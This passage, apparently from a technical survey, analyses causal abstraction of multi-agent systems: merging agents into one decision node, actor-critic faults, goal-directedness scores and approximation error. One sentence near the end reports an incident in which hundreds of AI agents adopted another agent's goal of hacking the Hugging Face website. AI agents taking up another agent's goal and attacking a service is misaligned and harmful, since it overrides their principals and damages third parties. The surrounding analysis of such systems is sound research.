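The last row of the table shows an intervention that swaps the critic's values, so that Q̃ becomes (0.66, 0.26). The actor switches to action 0, and the chance of a reward falls from 0.66 to 0.26. The high-level model has no corresponding intervention, because Q̃ belongs to no cluster and ω is undefined for interventions on it. Proposition 17 still holds, since the definition doesn't require ω to translate every low-level intervention.

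An analyst could reproduce the result by setting Ã* to 0, which gives the correct probabilities for the state and the reward. But that intervention represents someone overriding the actor. To know that it also matches the effect of corrupting the critic, the analyst has to work out how the actor responds to the new predictions, which only the low-level model shows. Putting Q and A in one cluster wouldn't help either, because the swap, like the repair of the lamp, would change only part of the cluster.

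If a permanent fault instead swaps whatever values the critic calculates, the critic still responds to changes in S̃ and R̃, but the actor picks the action with the lower chance of a reward. One could model this faulty system as a single agent that minimises reward. The original high-level model cannot represent the fault as an intervention, because the fault changes the equation for Ã*, while an intervention can only set Ã* to a fixed policy.

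The critic can be left out if its policy follows from rules that stay in the model and nobody needs to predict the effects of tampering with it. A safety engineer who wants to know what a hacked or faulty critic would do needs the model that includes the critic.

### Predictions for actions that the actor doesn't take

The critic's equation gives the correct value for both actions, but the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action that the actor takes. If the actor always takes action 1, predictions of (0.26, 0.66), (0, 0.66) and (1, 0.66) are equally good for the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues correctly describe the critic as playing a best response, but their equation also selects one best response among many.

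The result depends on this choice. Suppose the critic predicts 0 for any action the actor doesn't take. The low-level model then has two solutions. In one, the critic's values are (0, 0.66) and the actor takes action 1. In the other, they are (0.26, 0) and the actor takes action 0, so the critic never learns that action 1 is better. The one-agent model has only the first solution, so the abstraction fails for the same reason as in Hi-Lo.

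If the critic instead predicts 1 for any action that the actor doesn't take, there is no solution. When the actor takes action 1, the critic's values are (1, 0.66), so the actor prefers action 0. When the actor takes action 0, the values are (0.26, 1), so the actor prefers action 1. The critic would have an incentive to predict both values correctly if the actor occasionally tried each action, but the model allows only policies that always take the same action.

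### A critic that lags or is biased

Proposition 17 also assumes that the critic has fully adjusted to every change. In a real system, the critic adjusts by learning. Kenton and colleagues interpret an intervention on a mechanism node as a change that applies in every round of a repeated task. They observe the policies after learning has settled.

They illustrate this with an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a payoff. Its policy in round 2 depends on the choice and payoff in round 1. Marginalising those two variables produces a direct arrow from the payoff rule in round 1 to the policy in round 2. They then merge the mechanism nodes of the two rounds, which leaves one arrow from the payoff rule to the policy. The arrow summarises what the algorithm learns between rounds, so it does not represent how long the learning takes.

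Suppose we swap the two chances in S̃, so that action 0 becomes the better one, and the critic then moves each value 20% of the way towards its correct value in every round. After three updates, the critic's values are about 0.455 for action 0 and 0.465 for action 1, so the actor still takes action 1. The actor switches after the fourth update, whereas the one-agent model predicts an immediate switch.

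The delay can last forever if the critic learns only about the action the actor takes. On average, the critic's estimate for action 1 then falls from 0.66 towards 0.26, but not below it. The estimate for action 0 stays at 0.26, so the actor keeps taking action 1 unless random rewards push the estimate for action 1 below that. If training has ended, the critic doesn't adjust at all. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

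Bias matters less if it affects both actions equally. Adding 0.1 to both predictions gives 0.36 and 0.76, and the actor still takes action 1. The one-agent model needs the critic to rank the actions correctly after every change, not to predict their exact rewards.

Suppose the critic always adds 0.3 to its prediction for action 0. When the chance of state 1 after action 0 is 0.2, the actor compares 0.56 with 0.66 and still takes action 1. If that chance rises to 0.5, the true values are 0.5 and 0.66, but the critic predicts 0.8 and 0.66, so the actor switches to action 0. The one-agent model doesn't predict this switch. Because the bias is consistent, the analyst can still leave the critic out by changing the remaining agent's utility to the reward plus a bonus of 0.3 for action 0, provided that predictions can exceed 1.

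If the errors are irregular but never larger than ε, the actor's choice has an expected reward within 2ε of the best. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest a weaker rationality relation for agents that are only approximately rational. The actor's choices would count as rational under that relation, but a merged model that picks the other action would still fail the exact test. Jørgensen and colleagues also note that their models describe equilibria and don't naturally cover the learning that leads to them.

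### Longer tasks and ties

Jørgensen and colleagues prove the result for one time step. In a longer task, the critic must also predict later rewards, which depend on the actor's later choices, so the two policies depend on each other. If the critic is right about every action in every state, one can still solve a task of fixed length by working backwards. The rewards at the last step determine the last choice, which determines the predictions for the step before. But if the critic is right only about states the actor visits, the system can again settle on a worse plan.

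As with the fishing boats, the two models must also break ties in the same way. If the chance of a reward is 0.5 in both states, both equations give action 1. If the high-level agent took action 0, it would reach state 1 with probability 0.2 rather than 0.7, and the abstraction would fail.

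## What can the merged model say about a change to one member?

Repairing the lamp and corrupting the critic had no counterpart in the coarser model. The same problem arises whenever someone fixes, replaces or removes one member of a merged cluster, because ω translates only settings of the whole cluster.

A change to one member's payoffs is easier to handle than a change to one member's policy. Payoffs don't respond to anything, so the analyst can set the whole payoff cluster by keeping the other members' payoffs at their old values. Keeping the other members' policies at their old values would stop those members from responding to the change.

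The voting model of Jørgensen and colleagues uses this property of payoffs. Taxes or advocacy lower how much each citizen gains from pollution, and ω takes the full list of reductions as input, so a change to one citizen is a list with a single non-zero entry. If the voting rule maximises the citizens' summed utility, a reduction of 0.1 has the same effect whichever citizen in the country receives it. Under median voting, it has an effect only if it moves the median vote. The experiment draws reductions for all of a country's citizens together, so it doesn't test how well the fitted ω handles a change to one of them.

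### When D* records only a total

Suppose D* is the number of fishing boats that go out, and the harbour master keeps one boat in port. One might translate this order as "D* can be at most 1". The merged node would then choose the better of 0 and 1, using the same costs as before.

| Price | Boats out if owner 1 must stay | Boats out if owner 2 must stay | D* limited to at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
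| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a price of 4, only the first owner's trip is profitable, so it matters which boat stays in port. The limit on D* is the same whichever boat stays, so it cannot produce both outcomes. Forcing one of the 99 voters to vote yes had no counterpart in the merged model for a similar reason.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of abstraction are not well defined when interventions with different effects map to the same high-level intervention. They call the assumption that this doesn't happen the abstract invariance condition, and propose "projected abstractions" for mappings that violate it.

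The analyst can fix the boat model by also changing the group's costs. If the first owner must stay in port, sending out one boat costs 5 instead of 3, so the merged node's decision at a price of 4 is to send out no boats. But to make this change, the analyst has to look up the second owner's cost, which the total doesn't contain.

### When D* lists every action

If D* is the pair of actions, an order to agent 1 to pick action a restricts D* to the pairs that begin with a. This does not fix D* to a single value, so the order still has no counterpart among hard interventions on D*. But if the game has a potential φ, the analyst can express the order as a change in payoffs. What follows, like the earlier results on potentials, is an inference that Jørgensen and colleagues do not state.

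Suppose agent 1 must pay a fine for every action other than a, and the fine is larger than anything it could gain by disobeying. The fine depends only on agent 1's own action, so subtracting it from φ gives a potential for the new game. If the fine is large enough, a merged node that maximises the new potential chooses a pair with the highest φ among those that begin with a.

For any two actions d and d′ of agent 2,

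φ(a, d′) − φ(a, d) = U₂(a, d′) − U₂(a, d),

so the restricted node and agent 2 rank agent 2's options in the same way. Apart from ties, the merged model predicts agent 2's response correctly. The table checks this in two of the earlier games.

| Game | Player 1 must | Potential for player 2's options | Player 2's payoffs | Choice in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Hunt the stag | Stag 1, hares 0 | Stag 9, hares 8 | Stag |
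| Stag Hunt | Hunt hares | Stag 0, hares 7 | Stag 0, hares 7 | Hares |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate 0, defect 2 | Cooperate 3, defect 5 | Defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate 2, defect 3 | Cooperate 0, defect 1 | Defect |

The merger fails in the Stag Hunt when nobody intervenes, but fixing player 1's action leaves only one equilibrium, and the merged model is then correct.

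The merged model's prediction depends on the goal chosen for D*. If player 1 must cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the real player 2 defects, but a merged node that maximises the sum of the payoffs has player 2 cooperate too, because the payoffs then total 6 rather than 5.

In matching pennies, no single goal for the group correctly predicts how each player responds when the other's move is fixed. Write HT for "player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails". If player 1 must show heads, player 2 shows tails, so the group's utility must rank HT above HH. If player 2 must show heads, player 1 also shows heads, so HH must rank above TH. In the same way, forcing player 1 to show tails requires TH above TT, and forcing player 2 to show tails requires TT above HT. These four rankings form a cycle, so no utility function satisfies them all.

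### Surprises, coin tosses and removals

The restricted node assumes that agent 2 knows about the order. In the example where the two firms each produce 4, suppose a regulator makes firm 1 produce 6. If firm 2 knows, it produces (12 − 6)/2 = 3, which is also the value that maximises φ when x is 6. If firm 2 doesn't know, it still produces 4, and the analyst can fix D* at (6, 4), an ordinary setting of the whole cluster.

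When a change makes one member randomise, the analyst must require the members' actions in the merged model to be independent. Suppose agent 1 in Hi-Lo must toss a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1. Agent 2 cannot see the coin, so it picks 1, and the expected payoff is 1. If the merged node only had to give agent 1 the right odds, it could also match agent 2's action to the coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5.

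Removing a member is equivalent to fixing its action if some action has the same effects as being absent. A firm that closes is equivalent to a firm that produces 0, so the merged model correctly predicts that firm 2 will produce 6. The Stag Hunt's payoff table has no row for a missing hunter, so an analyst who removes a hunter needs new payoffs for the one who remains.

Replacing a member with someone who has different payoffs is a payoff intervention, so the usual limits on those apply.

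### With three or more agents

When at least two agents can respond, they may face a coordination problem among themselves. For example, suppose three agents share a payoff. If agent 1 picks 1, everyone receives 3 plus the number of other agents who pick 1. If agent 1 picks 0, everyone receives the Hi-Lo payoff for the actions of agents 2 and 3, which is 2 if both pick 1, 1 if both pick 0, and 0 otherwise.

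Agent 1 does better by picking 1 whatever the others do, and the others then do better by picking 1 as well. The only equilibrium is (1, 1, 1), with a payoff of 5, and a merged node also chooses it. But if someone makes agent 1 pick 0, agents 2 and 3 are left playing Hi-Lo. They may settle on (1, 1) or (0, 0), while the restricted merged node always chooses (1, 1) for them. An analyst who never tests that intervention would not notice this mismatch.

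As in the full game, the restricted node's choice is always an equilibrium among the agents who can still respond, so the prediction can fail only if those agents have more than one equilibrium. They have only one if φ is smooth and strictly concave and each agent can choose any number in an interval, because φ is still strictly concave in the remaining actions when some are fixed.

For example, with three firms and the same price rule as before, each firm produces 3. If firm 1 must produce 6, the other two produce 2 each. If firm 1 closes, they produce 4 each. A merged node that maximises the potential gives the correct outputs in all three cases.

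### Concurrent game structures

One can also ask what the members of a group can bring about, without asking what they would choose. A concurrent game structure represents this with a set of states. In each state, every agent has a list of available moves, and the agents' combined moves determine the next state. Labels record which facts hold in each state, and there are no payoffs. Lespérance, De Giacomo and colleagues write in *Abstraction of Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that such structures underlie the logics researchers use to check whether some agents can secure an objective whatever everyone else does.

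Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) show in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* how to build a concurrent game structure from a causal model. They divide the variables into agent-controlled variables and environment variables. Agents whose variables come earlier in the causal graph move earlier, and each move is an intervention on the agent's variable. Every combination of moves leads to a new state, so the structure is a tree.

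In their example, a car approaches an obstacle while its driver is distracted. The driver and an obstacle detector act first, which gives four combinations of actions, and a driving assistant then brakes or doesn't. The tree has 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states. If everyone follows the causal model, the driver keeps going, the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes and there is no collision.

Kerkhove and colleagues use the tree to connect two accounts of responsibility, one in which a group is responsible for an outcome if it caused it and another in which the group is responsible if it had a strategy to prevent it. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and changing the event alone would have changed the outcome. They show that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it while all the other agents followed the causal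 model. For example, the detector's signal is a but-for cause of there being no collision, because the assistant would not have braked without it.

This ability depends on how the others behave. If the assistant brakes regardless of the signal, the detector cannot bring about a collision. Strategic ability in the usual sense requires a strategy that works against every response from the others.

The equivalence also needs a condition that isn't checked in the published proof. Under the definition of causation that Kerkhove and colleagues use, a cause must be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. The driver and the detector together have a strategy that leads to a collision, in which the driver carries on as before and the detector stays silent. But the pair is not a cause of the safe outcome, because the detector's signal is already a cause by itself. The inference from having a strategy to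 being a cause therefore holds only for groups with no unnecessary members.

The construction covers only deterministic causal models with no loops and finitely many values for each variable, so it can't represent the loops between policies that arise in most of the games above. It also takes background conditions, such as whether there is an obstacle, as known. The paper leaves loops and chance to later work.

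### What carries over between the levels

The tree grows quickly because its size depends on the number of combinations of actions. In the research outline *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kerkhove (2025) planned to simplify such models with Beckers and Halpern's abstractions and to test them by checking which causal relations they preserve.

*Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2026) reports two results on this question. One is that abstracting a causal model and then generating its game structure leads to the same model as generating the game structure first and then abstracting it.

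In the fishing example, replacing the two decisions with the number of boats and then building the game structure gives one agent with three moves. Building the structure first gives two agents with four joint moves, and merging the two joint moves that send out one boat also leaves three. The comparison covers only what the owners can do, so it doesn't show that a merged decision-maker would choose the same number of boats as the owners.

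Kerkhove and colleagues also show that a causal dependency in the abstract model entails one in the detailed model. To see why this holds for constructive abstractions of deterministic models, suppose a high-level outcome changes when D* changes from one value to another. Each value corresponds to at least one set of low-level actions. Carrying out one such set for each value must produce low-level outcomes that translate to different high-level outcomes, so the low-level outcomes differ too.

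In a constructive abstraction, a dependency in the detailed model can be missing from the merged model. Suppose an advertisement persuades voter 1 to vote yes and dissuades voter 2 from voting yes, while the other 31 members of their group ignore it. The advertisement influences both votes in the detailed model, but it has no effect on the group in the model with group counts, because the number of yes votes stays the same. Other dependencies disappear because, as Kerkhove notes, a variable or event in one model may not exist in another.

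### What a group-level cause shows about a member

Suppose a board of three decides by majority to buy a building, and D* records only the decision. In the merged model, D* is a but-for cause of the purchase, because a different decision would have prevented it. Whether any one member's vote was also a but-for cause depends on how the three members voted.

| Votes for and against | Members who could each have prevented the purchase alone | Smallest groups that could have prevented it |
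|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | None | Any two members |
| 2–1 | Both who voted yes | Either member who voted yes |

If the vote was unanimous, the purchase depends on the three votes taken together, as it depends on D* in the merged model, but not on any single vote. The three votes together are not a minimal cause, since changing two of them is enough to change the outcome. If the chair alone decides and the other two votes are advisory, D* is still a cause of the purchase, although two members have no influence on it.

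Keeping every vote in D* lets the analyst tell these cases apart, but the answer can also depend on how the other members respond. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 1.5, one player defects and the other cooperates. If someone stops the defector without the other player knowing, nobody defects. If the other player knows, it defects instead because it gains 0.5, and the number of defectors stays at 1. Whether the first player affected the number of defectors therefore depends on what the second player knew.

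A member may also be able to prevent an outcome without being able to know how. In the two-bit game, suppose both agents always pick 0 and both bits turn out to be 1. They lose, though either agent could have won the game for both by picking 1. But agent 1 didn't know agent 2's bit, and if it had picked 1 whenever its own bit was 1, they would have lost when agent 2's bit was 0. A merged node that has access to both bits could have avoided every loss, so an analyst who judges the agents by that node would blame them for a mistake that neither could have recognised.

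## When is a collective decision-maker ruled out, or only an artefact of the description?

A merged model can predict a group's behaviour correctly even if D* has no goal in any useful sense. If utility is constant, for example, every choice is optimal, so a coin toss counts as a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues relate this to a classical finding in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a reward function from behaviour. The finding is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

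### What counts as a non-trivial agent

The requirement that a non-trivial agent behave differently in at least two contexts has a precise form in the definition of Jørgensen and colleagues. Let F(c) be the policy that a mechanism node S̃ adopts in context c. There must be two contexts, c and c′, for which

P(S | parents of S; c, F(c)) ≠ P(S | parents of S; c′, F(c′)).

Under this definition, the agent must sometimes act differently in two contexts even when it observes the same thing in both. Responding to a different observation doesn't count, because the definition holds the parents of S fixed.

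In the fishing boat example, the first owner's trips cost 3, and she knows the price when she chooses her policy. She therefore changes her policy when P̃ changes, which makes her a non-trivial agent. Suppose instead that she chooses her policy in advance and reads the price off a board each morning. Her policy can then be "go out if the price is above 3", whatever rule sets the price. She goes out on the same days as before, but her policy never changes. If nothing else that she responds to can change, she is no longer a non-trivial agent.

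### Fixed members and responsive groups

Proposition 16 of Jørgensen and colleagues gives conditions under which merging cannot produce a non-trivial agent. Let S* be a high-level variable in a strong mechanised abstraction. The proposition has two conditions:

- Every low-level mechanism node in the cluster for S̃* has an independent mechanism, meaning that it takes the same setting in every context.
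- The value mapping τ is injective on the parents of S*, meaning that no two low-level values of the parents share a translation.

The conclusion is that S̃* is not a non-trivial agent. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any two high-level contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, there are low-level interventions on the other clusters that ω translates into these contexts.
2. The mechanisms in the cluster for S̃* keep the same settings under both interventions. The variables in the cluster therefore depend in the same way on the variables in the parents' clusters.
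3. Translate both results with τ. Merging values of S itself does no harm, because the probability of a merged value is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Since τ is injective on the parents, knowing the translated parents is the same as knowing the original ones. The translated behaviour, given the parents, is therefore the same under both interventions.
4. The high-level model must reproduce this behaviour in both contexts. S* therefore behaves in the same way, given its parents, in any two contexts.

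The proposition applies to the fleet if both owners read the price off the board and their costs cannot change. Neither owner's policy then changes, so the fleet is not a non-trivial agent, even though it sends out the same boats at the same prices as before. The proposition also applies to the prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs cannot change, because each player defects whatever the other's policy is. If fines can vary, the players respond to them and the proposition no longer applies.

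### A fixed device that seems to respond

The following example, which does not come from Jørgensen and colleagues, shows that the condition that τ is injective on the parents is necessary. A variable X takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and a device outputs 1 only when X is 2. Its rule never changes. The analyst merges the values 1 and 2, so the high-level variable X* is either "0" or "1 or 2".

| Probabilities of X = 0, 1 and 2 | Probability that X* is "1 or 2" | Probability of output 1 | Probability of output 1 when X* is "1 or 2" |
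|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the high-level model, the device outputs 1 in half of the merged cases in one context and in 80% of them in the other, so it seems to change its policy in response to X̃*. The proof fails at step 3 because knowing that X* is "1 or 2" is not the same as knowing X.

For the abstraction to be valid, X̃* must keep all three probabilities, even though X* has only two values. If X̃* recorded only the probability of "1 or 2", ω would translate both interventions into the same setting, and the high-level model would have to assign output 1 a probability of both 0.25 and 0.4. The framework allows X̃* to keep all three because the value of a mechanism node is a parameter, and two different parameters can produce the same rule for X*.

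The abstraction can even be strong. Each high-level policy for the device specifies how often it outputs 1 when X* is "1 or 2". An engineer could implement any such policy by installing a device that treats 1 and 2 alike and randomises its output. ω is then defined for interventions that install such devices, but not for one that installs the original rule.

A warning sign in such models is that two settings of X̃* give X* the same distribution but have different effects downstream. This means X* has merged values whose difference matters.

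### When the analyst leaves out the real agent

Step 2 of the proof also assumes that every outside variable directly influencing the cluster belongs to the cluster of some parent of S*. The proposition doesn't state this assumption, and variable alignments can leave low-level variables out of all clusters, as with the critic in the actor-critic model.

Suppose a harbour lamp is on exactly when the first owner's boat is out. The owner again knows the price when she chooses her policy. The analyst leaves out her decision and keeps only the price P* and the lamp L*, with no arrow between them. The lamp is off at a price of 2 and on at 4 or 6. The lamp's wiring never changes, and L* has no parents whose values τ could merge, so both conditions of the proposition hold.

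The merged model is a strong mechanised abstraction if the only policies for L* are "always on" and "always off", since someone could rewire the lamp to carry out either one. L* also responds to the price and is a best responder for the utility L* × (P* − 3), which is the owner's utility with the lamp in place of her boat. The lamp is therefore a non-trivial agent in this model, which contradicts the proposition. Adding the missing assumption to the proposition excludes this case.

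### Is "non-trivial" too weak?

The definition of a non-trivial agent requires behaviour to change but doesn't require the utility to explain the change. A node that responds to anything is therefore a non-trivial agent, even with a constant utility. This makes Proposition 16 stronger because, where it holds, it rules out an agent with any utility. But meeting the definition is also only weak evidence that a node has a goal.

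For example, the device with merged values passes, but no utility explains its behaviour. When X* is "1 or 2", it sometimes outputs 0 and sometimes 1, and a best responder that did this would have to value both outputs equally. The utility therefore cannot explain why one output becomes more common. The merged players in matching pennies pass for a similar reason when their payoffs change.

A stricter definition could require two contexts in which the acceptable policies don't overlap, so that the goal forces a change of policy. The original fleet meets it, because the only acceptable choice is to send out no boats at a price of 2 and two boats at a price of 6. The device and the merged players in matching pennies fail. The lamp still passes. If the analyst assigns a utility of 1 to whatever a group does and 0 to everything else, any group whose choice is unique in every context also passes.

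### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Another approach is to ask how much a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a decision D with k possible actions, a policy π and a utility U, it is

MEG = max over m of E[log m(D | parents of D) − log(1/k)],

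where the average is over the system's actual behaviour under π. The candidates for m are policies that pursue U with different degrees of success. For every expected utility that some policy can reach, the candidate is the most random policy that reaches it. With one decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a larger β means a stronger preference for better actions. The score is the improvement of the best candidate's predictions over a uniform guess.

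In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best candidate does too, and it gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. A uniform guess gives them −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

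MacDermott and colleagues prove that the MEG score is 0 for any utility that the decision cannot influence. By the same reasoning, the score is 0 for a constant utility, which is a trivial goal that every variable has. Every policy reaches the same expected utility under a constant utility, so the only candidate is the uniform policy, which cannot improve on a uniform guess.

MacDermott and colleagues do not apply their score, MEG, to merged agents, but it is easy to calculate for the prisoner's dilemma. If D* records both actions, it has four possible values and always takes the value mutual defection. The potential function is highest at this outcome, so the score for the potential is log 4, or 1.39, which is the maximum. But the score for the sum of the players' payoffs is also 1.39, because mutual defection gives the lowest sum and MEG gives the same score for reliably minimising a utility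 as for reliably maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

With fixed payoffs, the merged players therefore get the highest possible MEG score without meeting the definition of a non-trivial agent. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in one setting, while the definition requires behaviour to change between settings. One could reasonably require a merged node to pass both tests, since a mechanised abstraction is meant to predict such changes.

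Goals that are easy to satisfy provide less evidence. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where one agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they extended the goal from one square to four along each of two edges, the optimal policy's score for the stated reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, with a low of 16.8 at three squares. When they used a neural network to search for the utility that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the real one predicted its behaviour better. A group's best-fitting goal could be too narrow for the same reason.

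### Which variables the goal can refer to

The score depends heavily on the variables in the model. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the utility can take any form, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as outcomes, and mention penalising complicated utilities as an alternative. Leaving out the actions may not be enough for a merged node. In the fishing example, the catch in tonnes always equals the number of boats out, so a utility based on the catch and the price can fit the fleet's behaviour as closely as one based on D*.

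The maximum score also depends on how much detail D* records. If D* records only the number of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, it has three values instead of four, and the maximum score falls from 1.39 to log 3, or 1.10, even though the players haven't changed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a goal is absent.

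They also criticise Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for finding agents, because it requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only when these labels are included, although the causal structure is essentially the same without them. The definition of a non-trivial agent also relies on mechanism nodes, and whether the boat owner meets it changes when she reads the price off a board.

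Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure of goal-directedness is objective. They object that in a maze without cheese, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. MEG gives every policy a score of 0 there, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness. Their objection about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a measure can distinguish these goals only if the model includes situations in which they lead to different actions.

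Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that move at the same time and compete for the cheese. They argue that goal-directedness becomes intractable to measure once we account for how each mouse's best choice depends on the other's. This seems too strong, because once both mice have settled on policies, an analyst can hold one mouse's policy fixed and calculate the other's score. Predicting how both would respond to a change is the hard part, because it requires solving the game.

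A newer method, which Rajcic and Søgaard attribute to a 2025 paper by Tom Everitt and others, estimates what a system can do and then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve. In the two-bit game, this would mean judging the agents against the best that separate agents can do, rather than against a merged node that sees both bits.

Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this requires strong assumptions, including that the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, according to the paper. They may well fail for a merged group too, since its members can settle on a different equilibrium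 in each new environment.

### Does agency depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent always depends on choices made by the observer. They start from four conditions for agency and claim that testing each one requires such a choice:

- **A boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
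- **Being the source of one's actions.** The answer depends on which causal variables are in the model.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a reward of zero fits every system.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

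Abel and colleagues call these choices together a reference frame. The boat owner with the price board is an example of the last choice, because she adapts to the price but her rule never changes. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

Mechanised abstraction makes much of the frame explicit, because the analyst has to state the variables, the clusters, the mappings τ and ω, and the rationality relation. Once these are fixed, whether the merged model predicts correctly is a question of fact.

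Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary but suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If evidence can improve the choice, it is not entirely arbitrary. Total cholesterol, for example, turned out to be a poor choice of variable. But predictive success doesn't always single out one frame. The model with the harbour lamp predicts correctly even though it assigns the owner's goal to the lamp.

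Other writers disagree about whether dependence on a frame is a problem. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also defines agents relative to a chosen level of description, but denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because its claims compare systems under matching choices. By that standard, an analyst comparing how closely two committees resemble a single agent should use the same kinds of variables and interventions for both. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) is more critical of accounts that model agents from the outside, because their results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

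In biology, *DiFrisco and Gawne response* defends agency as a real property of organisms even though it arises from molecular and evolutionary mechanisms. It compares agency to phase transitions, which are real although they arise from interactions between molecules. By the same reasoning, a fleet may be an agent even though two owners' decisions fully explain what it does. But the comparison doesn't help decide which groups are agents.

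The question matters in practice for groups of AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The paper treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" for measuring such systems as future work.

In the meantime, an analyst can add detail to the model and see whether the apparent agent remains. If we separate the values 1 and 2 in the device example, the device's response to context disappears. If we put the boat owner back into the lamp model, she responds to the price and the lamp only copies her. If we split the original fleet into its two owners, both still respond to the price, and the merged model still predicts how many boats go out. The fleet's response is therefore not an artefact of merging the owners. This check covers only details the analyst knows about,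 so it cannot prove that no artefact remains.

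## How is the error of an approximate merger measured, and how large has it been?

Merging a real group's decision nodes into one rarely gives exact predictions, so an analyst needs to know how large the errors are. The measured error depends on how the analyst defines the distance between two outcomes and how they combine the errors from different interventions.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended the exact theory to models that are only roughly right. Its running example is a climate model that replaces wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific with two variables. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The model helps predict the climate even though its predictions don't exactly match those of the detailed model.

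### The largest error

The basic measure of Beckers and colleagues starts from a distance d between high-level states, such as the difference between two numbers of boats. For every allowed intervention i and noise setting u, the analyst finds the distance between the translated low-level result and the high-level prediction. The error is the largest of these distances:

error = max over i and u of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i))).

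As before, L and H give the states the two models reach, and τ_U translates noise settings. The analyst uses whichever τ_U makes the error smallest. The error is zero exactly when the high-level model is a τ-abstraction.

If the noise settings have known probabilities, the analyst can average over them and take the maximum only over interventions. To compare two models of the same variables, Beckers and colleagues also offer the probability that the distance d reaches some threshold, a measure for people who worry only about serious mistakes. They let the user choose d. For example, a researcher who cares about people's height but not their gender can give errors about gender a weight of zero.

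One high-level intervention can correspond to several low-level ones, and some may be unlikely. For example, the merged fishing model predicts a profit of 3 when one boat goes out at a price of 6, but the real profit is 1 if the boat belongs to the second owner, so the largest error is 2. If a harbour master who wants one boat out sends the first owner's boat 90% of the time, the expected error is 0.2.

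Beckers and colleagues allow for this with an "intervention distribution", which gives the probability of each way of carrying out a high-level intervention. Every low-level intervention that translates into the high-level one must have a positive probability, so an analyst using this measure can give an awkward case little weight but cannot exclude it.

### The average error

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, average over the interventions themselves:

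error = E[D(τ(P_L[do(i)]), P_H[do(ω(i))])], with i drawn from a distribution η.

Here D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and η weights interventions by how much they matter to the user. For example, a policymaker might give little weight to a policy too expensive to carry out.

The largest error and the average error can rank two mergers differently. Suppose one merged model of the fishing fleet always has one boat going out and another always has two. Interventions set the price to 2, 4 or 6 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8.

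| Price | Probability | Boats that go out | Error of "always 1" | Error of "always 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest error | | | 1 | 2 |
| Average error | | | 0.85 | 0.25 |

"Always 1" has the smaller maximum error, while "always 2" has the smaller average error. The average also depends on η. If the three prices were equally likely, the average error would be 0.67 for "always 1" and 1 for "always 2".

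Dyer and colleagues warn that a low average can hide a large error for one intervention. The average still limits how common large errors are, because errors can't be negative. If the average is 0.25, at most one intervention in eight, weighted by η, can have an error of 2 or more, and in the table the figure is one in twenty. They also prove a similar bound that replaces the average error with a quantity one can estimate from simulation runs. This bound is looser because that quantity includes the simulator's own randomness, so it is usually positive even for a perfect model.

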